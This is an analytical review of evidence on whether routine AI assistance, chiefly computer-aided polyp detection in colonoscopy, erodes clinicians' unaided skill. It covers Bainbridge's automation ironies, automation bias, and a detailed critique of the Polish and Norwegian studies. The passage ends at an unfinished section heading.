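# Measuring whether routine AI assistance erodes human skill

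## Unaided skill and the ways it can decline

Skill erosion, often called deskilling, is a decline in how well people do a task on their own after they come to rely on a machine for it. Psychologists raised this worry about power stations and aircraft long before doctors, programmers and students began to work with AI every day. Skill erosion is hard to measure because, once a workplace adopts an AI system, its routine records cover the combined performance of people and the AI. That combined performance can improve for years while people get worse at working alone.

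In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) is AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen during the procedure. *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* covers three endoscopists at a rural medical centre, who found at least one adenoma in 30.1% of procedures before CADe was introduced and in 35.8% of procedures with it. The increase was probably good for patients, but it doesn't show whether the doctors' unaided skill changed. With CADe switched off, they might still have found adenomas in 30% of procedures, or in only 25%.

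The gap between joint and solo results also appears in the laboratory. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who used the AI solved an average of 0.22 more puzzles per minute correctly with it than they did alone in the last phase.

### Where the concern comes from

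*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how automation erodes operators' skill in process plants and on flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine control of how much to adjust and when, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". People also recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Operators tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they then need more skill than usual.

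Bainbridge also saw that the problem changes between generations of operators. The first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand and relied on that experience, which their successors could not be expected to have. She proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She suggested that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training because they so rarely need a human.

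Her case rests mostly on argument. The studies she cited on manual control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, rather than following the same operators before and after automation. Later research on pilots has partly revised her picture. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that pilots' hand-flying skill largely survived automation, while their ability to diagnose faults and decide what to do next suffered more.

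### Four quantities

"How good is this person now?" has several answers once AI is part of the job, and they can move in different directions.

Assisted performance is how well the person and the AI do the task together. It is usually the only one of the four that an organisation records without special effort.

Unaided performance is how well a person does the task with the AI switched off. It can be measured on AI-off days, while the person still uses the AI the rest of the time, or in a withdrawal phase, after the person has worked without it for some time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) used the first kind of measurement at four Polish centres, where the date determined whether the AI was on. Endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before the AI was introduced. Afterwards, they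 found them in 25.3% of procedures with AI and 22.4% without it.

The fourth quantity is performance after retraining, which shows how much skill an organisation can recover and what that takes. Researchers can measure it much as they measure the others. In *Impact of a scalable training program on the quality of colonoscopy performance*, endoscopists took a 30-minute interactive online course on obstacles to finding adenomas. The researchers compared each physician's detection rate before and after the course, allowing for trends over time, and related the change to patients' later risk of cancer.

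A little arithmetic shows why all the unaided measurements are worth having. Let B be the baseline (the score before AI), U the unaided score on AI-off days, W the unaided score after withdrawal and R the score after retraining. Then:

B − U = (W − U) + (R − W) + (B − R)

The total decline, on the left, is the sum of a part that recovers once AI use stops, a part that retraining restores and a part that remains. Suppose an endoscopist scored 30% at baseline, 24% on AI-off days, 28% after two months without AI and 29.5% after a refresher course. Of the six points lost, four returned without teaching, 1.5 returned after the course and 0.5 did not return. An employer who had measured only U would know that the score had fallen six points, but not how much of that loss could be recovered.

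The identity always holds as arithmetic, but it describes skill only if the patients were similar at every stage and nothing else changed between stages. A good retraining course may also improve people who never lost any skill, in which case R is above B and the last term is negative.

### Erosion and its neighbours

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, define deskilling as the decline, through reduced practice, of skills a person already had. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a group of accountants who fit that definition well. They had used an automated accounting system, not an AI one, for more than a decade, and when it was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

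Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because assistance was there from the start. Natali and colleagues call it upskilling inhibition. Lenharo reports an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who asked 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task and then quizzed them on what they had learnt. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. The assisted half averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The quiz covered material from the task itself, so it measured learning rather than the loss of an existing skill. Someone who has lost a skill can be compared with their own earlier performance, but someone who never had it can only be compared with others who trained without AI. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, add mis-skilling, in which a trainee acquires a flawed competency that looks like real learning.

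Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion, or its failure to flag a problem, when one's own judgement would have been better. It occurs while the AI is in use. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers still had their skill, since they did better alone, but they did not apply it when they had the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to daily practice.

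Deskilling and automation bias are easy to confuse. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the medical journal *Endoscopy*, describes deskilling as the erosion of an endoscopist's performance by over-reliance on AI, and calls that over-reliance automation bias. Natali and colleagues found that some writers treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others as its result. Both may be true, but a study needs to distinguish automation bias from deskilling, because automation bias lowers assisted performance on the cases the AI gets wrong, while deskilling lowers unaided performance on any case.

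Deliberate reallocation of effort is harder to separate from other causes of decline. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists with reliable AI cues might spend less time scanning every frame and more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall and judging which lesions matter. Their unaided detection would then drop, but their work as a whole might improve. The letter's authors regard this as harmful only where institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong, though which abilities those are is disputed. They also say the Polish data show reallocation already happening. That claim goes too far, because Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. Demonstrating reallocation would require measuring the work that received the extra effort and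 finding that it had improved.

### Two routes to a lower score

When unaided performance does fall in someone who once had the skill, there are at least two ways it could have come about.

One way unaided skill can decline is through lack of practice, as Bainbridge described. When AI does part of a task, the person does that part less often and their ability weakens. This decline should be slow, because someone with twenty years of experience does not lose the skill in two weeks. Recovery should also be slow, because the person has to rebuild the ability by using it. How much practice a person loses depends on how often they use AI, and someone who works without it every other day still practises a good deal.

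The other is a changed habit, where the person can still do the task but goes about it differently, for instance by waiting for the machine's cue. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, found something like this when they tracked the eyes of 21 people, novices and experienced staff, who watched 29 short colonoscopy videos twice, three weeks apart, once with CADe and once without. With CADe, the median distance their eyes travelled fell from about 249 cm to 233 cm. In the videos that contained no polyp, where viewers had to keep searching, it fell from 369 cm to 330 cm, or about 11%. The researchers suggest that viewers moved their eyes less because they were waiting for a box to appear. In a letter printed alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Levartovsky and Kopylov say that endoscopists may end up looking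 for the AI's marks instead of polyps.

A habit like that can form within days. It may also disappear soon after the AI is removed, once the person notices that no boxes are appearing. The eye-tracking experiment supports only part of this account. It shows that gaze changes at once when CADe is on, but not that the shorter search carries over to days when CADe is off, as a decline in unaided performance would require. Participants also knew beforehand which version they were about to see, and they found a median of 16 out of 17 polyps both with and without CADe.

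A toy model shows how much the timing matters. In it, each route can take an endoscopist at most six points below a baseline of 30%, and the loss after t weeks of AI use is 6 × (1 − e^(−t/τ)). About 63% of the eventual loss has happened after τ weeks. Once the AI is gone, the loss shrinks with the same τ. The values of τ, invented for illustration, are 26 weeks for lack of practice and one week for a changed habit.

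| When unaided performance is measured | Lack of practice | Changed habit |
|---|---|---|
| After 2 weeks of AI use | 29.6% | 24.8% |
| After 52 weeks of AI use | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| 3 weeks after removal, following 52 weeks of use | 25.4% | 29.7% |

A researcher who tests people only once, after a year, sees 24.8% or 24.0%, depending on whether they have lost practice or changed a habit. A few hundred colonoscopies are too few to distinguish those figures, and any mixture of the two causes could produce the same result. The early test and the test after the AI is removed do distinguish the causes, by about four or five points each. People who have lost practice need practice, while people whose habits have changed may need little more than to be told that they are working without AI.

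Real cases will be less clear-cut. A lasting habit can lead to a lack of practice, because someone who searches less for a year also gets less practice at searching. Working without the AI during the withdrawal phase is also practice, so the skill may already be recovering while the researcher measures it, and the first cases after removal deserve separate attention. Even in those cases, performance may understate the underlying skill, because a person who has just lost the AI may lack a current picture of the situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing.

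### The adenoma detection rate

Much of the evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, largely because endoscopists already have an accepted performance measure, the adenoma detection rate (ADR). The ADR is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. European guidelines set a minimum ADR of 25% for screening examinations, and American guidelines set a minimum of 35%.

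Doctors trust the adenoma detection rate (ADR) because it predicts interval cancers, which are cancers that turn up after a colonoscopy that seemed clear. *Twenty-Five Years of Colorectal Cancer Screening in the Czech Republic* cites results from the Polish screening programme, where patients whose endoscopists had an ADR below 11% were about eleven times as likely to develop interval cancer as patients whose endoscopists reached 20% or more. That multiple is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 87. Larger studies give a steadier figure. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, each extra percentage point of ADR is associated with about a 3% lower relative risk of interval cancer. The evidence base is large for a medical quality measure. One American cohort, which Lee discusses in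 *Time to Increase Adenoma Detection Rate Benchmarks for Screening Colonoscopies*, included 735,396 patients and 383 physicians.

Most of this evidence compares better and worse endoscopists, who may differ in other ways. Evidence of change within the same person is more relevant to skill erosion, and the Czech review reports that when an endoscopist's ADR improves, interval cancers and deaths among that doctor's patients go down. It is reasonable to infer that a fall in ADR caused by AI would raise them again, but this evidence does not show it directly.

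ADR also doesn't measure how many adenomas a doctor finds in each patient, so a doctor who finds one and misses three scores the same as a doctor who finds all four. In studies where patients had two colonoscopies in succession, the first missed about 26% of adenomas. The number of adenomas found per procedure captures some of the information ADR omits. In *Patient- and endoscopist-related risk factors and etiological categorization of post-colonoscopy colorectal cancer*, that number had a statistically significant association with later cancer, while ADR did not. The comparison included only ten endoscopists, all with an ADR above 44%, so it is better evidence that the count is useful than that ADR is flawed.

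Many calculations of ADR, including that of Budzyń and colleagues, also omit sessile serrated lesions. These flat growths can become cancerous too and are harder to see, so a loss of vigilance might show there first. Neither ADR nor any other detection rate measures false alarms. Troya's viewers mistook normal tissue for a polyp in a median of six videos with CADe on, compared with four without it.

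A person's measured performance can also fall because of a change in case mix, the make-up of the cases they handle. In the Polish data, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, an endoscopist whose share of older patients fell from 60% to 40% would see their ADR drop from about 27% to about 23% with no change in skill. That is most of the size of the drop in the Polish study, though Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

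### Why worry and confidence are poor substitutes

Asking people whether they are losing their skills is much easier than testing them. In early 2026, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 88% of responding US physicians were at least mildly concerned that AI tools would lead to a loss of skills. The question was about concern over the future, so the answers don't measure whether anyone's skill had changed. 70% of the physicians were somewhat or very concerned about skill loss among medical students and residents, compared with 28% about their own. Trainees may be at greater risk, or people may find it easier to imagine decline in others, and a survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

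Confidence is also a poor measure of unaided skill. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed the same people over three waves and found that their confidence in solving difficult problems without AI declined, which the paper calls skill erosion. But people can lose confidence without losing skill, for example if they learn from the AI how hard the problems always were. Conversely, in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), an experiment on spotting false news with AI help, 27% of participants reported getting better at it while their measured performance fell.

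*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that in surveys, heavier AI users tend to do worse on self-reported or measured critical thinking, but that a comparison at one point in time does not establish decline. People who already found such thinking difficult may use AI more.

Much of the medical literature on deskilling has so far been indirect in this way. The systematic part of Natali and colleagues' review lists 22 sources, of which six are interview studies about attitudes and beliefs and the other sixteen are reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

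## The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń and colleagues searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, up to the end of November 2024 and found guidelines and reviews that warned of deskilling in colonoscopy, but no original research on whether it happens. Their own study appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, and most arguments about AI and medical skill now start from it. It is retrospective and observational, meaning the researchers compared records of past colonoscopies and did not decide who would work with AI, or when, for the study.

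### How the four centres used AI

The four centres were taking part in ACCEPT (Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention), a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. ACCEPT assigns people to colonoscopy with or without AI by date, and the equipment switches the AI on or off automatically. The trial studies people who come for screening, but the equipment follows the same schedule for every patient, including those who come because of symptoms or for a check after earlier polyps. Budzyń and colleagues studied these diagnostic patients.

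The centres introduced the AI, a CADe system made by Olympus, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The researchers compared about three months before its introduction with about three months after, from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the AI. They also excluded endoscopists who had not worked in both periods, and patients with inflammatory bowel disease, earlier bowel surgery or a known lesion. That left 2,177 procedures: 795 before the AI was introduced, 648 afterwards without it and 734 afterwards with it.

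Nineteen endoscopists performed all the colonoscopies. Each had already done more than 2,000, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience, so any decline would be a loss of existing skill rather than a failure to develop it.

Random assignment by date allows a reasonable comparison between AI days and AI-off days in the same winter. But the main result compares AI-off days in the winter with ordinary days in the autumn, and that comparison was not randomised. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a critical appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, adds that it is unclear whether all the later unaided patients had been randomised to that group.

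### What fell and what held steady

In colonoscopies done without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 afterwards. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (p = 0.0089). The 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be small or could be more than a third of the original rate.

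Budzyń and colleagues then adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, and allowed for differences between endoscopists. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. An ADR of 28.4% corresponds to odds of about 0.40 (the chance of finding an adenoma divided by the chance of not finding one). Multiplying by 0.69 gives odds of 0.27, or an ADR of about 21.5%. Adjustment makes the fall slightly larger, about seven points instead of six, mainly because 45.4% of the later patients were men, against 38.0% of the earlier ones, and men have more adenomas.

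The other measures are less clear. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the change was not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.071). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* counts this among the results that are difficult to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. That reading is too harsh. The average fell by a fifth, as did the ADR, but the number of adenomas varies far more from patient to patient because most people have none and a few have many, so a fall of the same proportion is harder to establish.

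A more awkward result is that the average number of adenomas found in patients with at least one barely changed, from 1.91 before the AI was introduced to 1.92 after. If the endoscopists had begun to overlook more adenomas everywhere, they should have found fewer in patients with several, which would have tended to lower the average. A steady average fits better with fewer patients having adenomas, or with endoscopists' attention lapsing for whole procedures. However, the confidence interval extends about a third of an adenoma in either direction, so this evidence is weak.

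The rate of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal and closer to cancer, was nearly unchanged, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. The endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique points out that cancers and large polyps are much more obvious than small ones. If so, less vigilant endoscopists would miss small adenomas first, and a steady rate of advanced ones would be weak evidence about skill. The steady rate is also mild evidence against the idea that the later patients were simply healthier, because healthier patients should have had fewer advanced adenomas too. Both arguments are limited by the small numbers, and the confidence interval for the comparison includes a fall in advanced adenomas of almost half.

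Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that ADR predicts later cancer because it reflects how thoroughly an endoscopist inspects the bowel, and that the value of finding a few more tiny adenomas with AI is unclear. By the same reasoning, a fall in unaided ADR would be worrying even if every missed adenoma were tiny, since it could mean less thorough inspection in general.

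### Centres that started high

The ADR fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts. Budzyń and colleagues give each centre's counts for the earlier period and for both periods combined, and subtracting the first from the second gives the later counts.

| Centre | Before AI | After, AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
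| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell furthest at centres 1 and 3, which had started with the highest rates. Siddique concludes that the best performers declined the most after using AI. Budzyń and colleagues offer two other explanations: centres with low rates had less room to fall, and the large falls could be regression to the mean.

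Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by one nearer the average. A centre's ADR over 200 procedures depends on its doctors' skill and on which patients it happened to see. The centre with the highest ADR of the four probably had some good luck as well as good doctors. Luck does not carry over to the next 200 patients, so the centre's ADR tends to fall even if its doctors' skill has not changed.

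A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. With 200 procedures and an ADR near 28%, a centre's rate has a standard error of about three points. The four starting rates had a standard deviation of about eight points, so most of the difference between the centres was real, and chance accounts for about 15% of a centre's distance from the average. Centre 3 started 11 points above the average and should have dropped by a little under two points through chance alone, but it dropped by 12. Other temporary influences, such as a change in the rota or a run of older patients, would add to the expected drop, and four centres are too few for a precise estimate.

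Regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at centres 2 and 4, which started below the average, but neither rose. It may explain part of why the falls differed between centres, but it cannot explain why the rate fell across all four centres combined, unless somebody chose these centres or months because their rates were high, and there is no sign of that.

The claim about top performers is weaker than the overall result. ADR fell by 10.0 points in Centres 1 and 3 combined and by 2.6 points in Centres 2 and 4 combined. The 7.4-point difference has a standard error of about 4.5, so chance could well have produced it even without regression to the mean. The comparison is also between centres, not individual doctors. Only four endoscopists raised their ADR, but Budzyń and colleagues warn that each did too few procedures for a reliable individual result. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist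 at Temple University Hospital, said in a news article carried by The Hospitalist that his own ADR could vary by eight points or more by chance in a dataset of that size.

The comparison between male and female endoscopists shows the same pattern. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women started higher and ended at the same rate as the men, which is a reason to doubt that AI affects women's skill more than men's.

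### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme from 1 January 2022 until December. According to Medexpress' *changes in screening for colorectal cancer*, the National Health Fund was to finance screening colonoscopy from the same year, in place of an earlier national cancer programme. The Polish Ministry of Health (2022) added the screening programme to its list of guaranteed health services in a regulation dated 24 June. These changes were unrelated to AI, but the suspension began within six weeks of the AI's arrival.

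The data cover hardly any period in which the endoscopists had AI and the screening programme was running as usual. Each centre had done about 200 eligible procedures in roughly three months before the AI was introduced. At that pace, the 100 procedures that the researchers dropped would have taken about six weeks, until well into January. With screening patients in December, the centres may have reached 100 sooner, but most of the later procedures must still have taken place after the suspension.

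With no screening patients, the centres had room for more people from the diagnostic waiting list, and the number of procedures in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this extra work alone could have lowered detection, because doctors had less time or were more tired. Osmani adds that new technology often comes with workflow changes, which the researchers did not measure.

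The size of the increase is uncertain. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 of the earlier procedures. Their counts would rarely match so closely if each centre had included every procedure over three months, so the earlier sample may have stopped at about 200 per centre. If so, workload rose by less than the difference between the totals. But the later total leaves out the 100 procedures dropped at each centre, and including them would make the increase larger.

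Patients from the waiting list may also have been less likely to have adenomas. Taking the totals at face value, about 42% of the later patients were additional ones. If the other 58% still had an ADR of 28.4%, the additional patients would need an ADR of about 14% for the overall rate to fall to 22.4% with no change in skill. That is half the earlier rate and close to the 14.8% that Budzyń and colleagues found in patients under 60. But the later patients were only slightly younger, with a median age of 59 against 62, and the researchers had adjusted for age. A change in patients could explain the whole fall only if the additional patients differed greatly in ways the records do not show.

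The records can't rule out a change in the patients. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 537 of the 1,443 unaided patients, or 37% (35.1% before the AI was introduced and 39.8% afterwards). The adjusted analysis divided patients into those with alarm symptoms and everyone else, so it grouped the unknown cases with routine follow-ups and bowel complaints. The ADR fell within every category of reason, by between 4.2 and 20.8 points, so a shift of patients from one category to another is unlikely to explain the fall. But the patients within a category, especially "unknown", could still have changed. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains after the adjustments.

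Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on withdrawal time, the minutes an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out. Endoscopists who rush this step find fewer adenomas. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy: A Tool, Not a Necessity for Experts*, the mean withdrawal time fell from 10.4 minutes in 434 colonoscopies before AI to 9.3 minutes in 380 done with it. Even if the Polish centres had recorded a similar drop, it would have been hard to interpret, because shorter inspections could result from a fuller schedule or from a habit of relying on the AI.

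The study can't rule out any of these alternatives because every centre received the AI. A fifth Polish centre that lost its screening patients in January but never received the AI would have shown the effect of the suspension alone. A later section covers how to choose such comparison groups and what to do when there are none.

Budzyń and colleagues address the concern that something else changed over time. They kept the periods short and argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists would hardly change in a few months. But if these doctors' skills are that stable, it is also harder to believe that AI eroded them in that time. Osmani similarly asks whether the doctors could truly have lost skill so quickly or had only changed their habits.

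If AI caused the fall, a changed habit is a much more likely explanation than lack of practice, because the endoscopists still worked unaided about half the time. In the later period, each did an average of 39 procedures with AI and 34 without it in the analysed data, plus some of those the researchers dropped. Budzyń and colleagues also lean towards a changed habit, and suggest that people who get used to a decision aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Among other evidence, they cite a mammography experiment in which readers' detection fell when they expected AI support. That experiment is an imperfect match, because the Polish endoscopists could see on AI-off days that they had no support.

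### The procedures with AI switched on

The 734 AI-assisted procedures from the same winter should help separate a change in patients from a loss of skill. Endoscopists found adenomas in 186 of them (25.3%), compared with 22.4% on AI-off days and 28.4% in the autumn. Neither difference is statistically significant. The adjusted odds ratio for the AI-assisted procedures against the autumn is 0.80 (interval 0.63 to 1.02). A simple calculation puts the detection rate on AI days 2.9 percentage points above that on AI-off days (interval about −1.5 to 7.5).

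One explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. In that case, the endoscopists were as skilled as before, and the AI slightly raised a detection rate that would have been lower anyway. The other explanation is that the endoscopists lost some skill and the AI made up only part of the loss.

Which explanation fits better depends on how much the AI normally helps. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same device raised the ADR by about 20% in relative terms. With the same patients and skills, a rate of 28.4% should have risen to about 34% on AI days, but the actual rate was about a quarter lower than that. On AI-off days the rate was about a fifth lower than in the autumn. A change in patients would produce similar drops on both kinds of day, since both drew on the same patients. A loss of attention should have lowered the rate less on AI days, because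 the AI marks polyps even when the doctor is inattentive.

Bhuta's account of how endoscopists miss polyps shows a weakness in that argument. An endoscopist can overlook a polyp that is in view, or can fail to bring it into view by not opening the folds of the bowel or cleaning the surface. CADe helps only with polyps in view, so if the Polish endoscopists had become less careful about exposing the bowel wall, their detection would have dropped both on days with CADe and on days without it.

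The calculation also changes if the device helps less in routine work than in trials. At Zhou's hospital, Stanford, a three-month trial of a different CADe system found an ADR of 40.1% with the AI and 41.8% without it, not a statistically significant difference. If AI adds nothing in ordinary use, the expected rate on AI days is 28.4%, and the observed rate was three points lower than expected on AI days and six points lower on AI-off days. That looks more like a loss of skill that the AI partly offset. The Polish data are too imprecise to determine how much the device helped, because the interval for the gain runs from slightly below zero to more than seven points.

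### Were the control groups in AI trials weakened too?

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that randomised trials in favour of AI may overstate its benefit. In many such trials, researchers compare colonoscopies done with and without AI, and treat the unaided ones as ordinary care. But if the same endoscopists work in both arms, those working unaided also use AI regularly. If that makes them worse at working alone, their unaided results fall below those of ordinary care, which makes the benefit of AI look larger than it is.

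Call the ADR with AI A, the unaided rate during the trial U, and the same doctors' rate before they had used AI B. The benefit that a trial reports is A − U, and it has two parts:

A − U = (A − B) + (B − U)

A − B is patients' gain over the care they had before, and B − U is the loss that AI exposure caused in the control arm. For the Polish centres, the sum is 2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0. A researcher with only the winter data would report that AI raised detection by 2.9 points, but patients were 3.1 points worse off than in the autumn, provided that the two groups of patients were comparable.

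Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which the ADR was 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without it. If using AI had already lowered the control-arm endoscopists' ADR by six points, only two points of the eight-point difference would be an improvement over care before AI.

That is a large claim to rest on one before-and-after comparison, and any doubt about the comparison applies to the claim too. To the extent that the Polish patients changed, B − U reflects a difference between patients and is not evidence about trials elsewhere. Zhou also objects that the argument is hard to support without going through the design of each trial. Where different doctors staffed the two arms, for instance, those in the control arm may never have used AI. Someone could test the idea with existing data. If it is right, control-arm detection should fall as a trial proceeds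 and should be lower than the same doctors' rates before the trial.

*Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* reports a randomised trial with highly experienced endoscopists. AI brought no additional benefit, and the control group's ADR was higher than the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial. A defender of the weakened-control idea could argue that AI shows no advantage where control groups stay strong, while a sceptic could argue that using AI did not visibly weaken anyone in this trial. The trial fits either view because the planning figure was only an assumption, not a measure of those doctors' earlier performance.

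In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues write that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI, in contrast with the randomised trials. Weakened control groups would help to explain the contrast, since a hospital that compares its results before and after introducing AI has a comparison group from before its doctors used it. More ordinary explanations are that doctors who volunteer for a trial may use the AI more attentively than doctors whose hospital simply installs it, and that the patients in before-and-after studies can differ between the two periods, as they do in the Polish study.

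### The letters and the reply

In December 2025 the journal published letters from three groups. The letters are mostly about what the fall would mean if it were real, and none discusses the screening suspension or the missing records at length.

Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the study understates the problem. Its ADR leaves out sessile serrated lesions, and they argue that current CADe systems do not warn an endoscopist who is inspecting too quickly or leaving parts of the bowel wall hidden. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues agree that any deskilling could be greater for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort, and say that this needs testing in clinical trials. They left these lesions out to match the definition of ADR in the large studies that linked it to cancer.

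Kyle Lam's letter is about less experienced endoscopists, whom the study did not include. The reply accepts that the question is important, particularly for training, and that evidence on it is scarce.

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the result is not a reason to retreat from AI. Besides suggesting that endoscopists may be redirecting their effort, they want hospitals to decide openly which tasks to hand over, audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI off. Separate audits would be useful even if their interpretation of the Polish data is wrong. If the four centres had recorded only their combined results, they would have seen a smaller fall and could not have told whether it came from the procedures done with AI or those done without it.

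The reply is more cautious than the researchers' first public statements. In an article carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall, which they had seen in several centres and among most endoscopists, "points to a genuine change in behavior". In December they described the work as "hypothesis-generating" and said the field needed high-quality clinical studies to find out whether the effect was real. They asked for particular care with control conditions and changes over time. The paper had already called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works under both conditions in random order.

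The reply describes the result less precisely than the paper does. It says performance fell after AI "was withdrawn", but the Polish centres never withdrew it, and endoscopists switched between days with and without AI throughout the winter. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) distinguish this switching from withdrawal in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial that shares an author with the Polish study. They measured unaided work after removing the AI altogether, found no significant decline, and suggest that the Polish effect may fade once AI use stops.

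## Colonoscopy studies that found no lasting decline

A trial in Norway and an observational study in Japan also measured how well endoscopists work without AI after using it, and neither found a decline. Both include more colonoscopies than the Polish study, but each has weaknesses, and neither can rule out a moderate loss of skill.

### Removing the AI in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at a university hospital, a local hospital and a busy outpatient practice between November 2021 and June 2025. All the endoscopists worked through the same three phases, first without AI, then with GI Genius, a CADe system that Medtronic distributes, and then without AI again. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies per phase, and the analysis covers 5,013. Six endoscopists, the experienced group, had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had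 done between 100 and 1,000.

The results come from Norway's national endoscopy registry. Its quality measure is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Endoscopists estimate the size by comparing the polyp with an instrument, so the measure needs no laboratory result. Unlike the Polish ADR, it includes serrated lesions but excludes polyps under 5 mm.

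| Group | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

All seven members of the inexperienced group found more polyps while the AI was on. Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues report observing neither learning nor deskilling.

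The trial's finding of "no significant change" is compatible with a wide range of changes. For the experienced group, the lower end of the interval is an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. That is a loss of about five percentage points, almost a fifth of the original rate. The upper end would mean a gain of about two points. For the inexperienced group, the range runs from 27% to more than 38%.

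The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise from 30% to 35%, because they expected AI to produce a lasting improvement in detection. They cite a power of 87%, meaning an 87% chance of detecting such a change if it is real, but that figure is correct only for both groups combined. Given each group's actual sample size, the chance of detecting a five-point difference between the first and last phases was about 70% for the experienced endoscopists and little more than 40% for the inexperienced ones.

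The Norwegian and Polish results also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Polish odds ratio for unaided work was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. That overlaps the interval for the experienced Norwegians, and a rough test of the difference between the two ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07. A true odds ratio of about 0.8 would fit both studies.

### Who did the last phase

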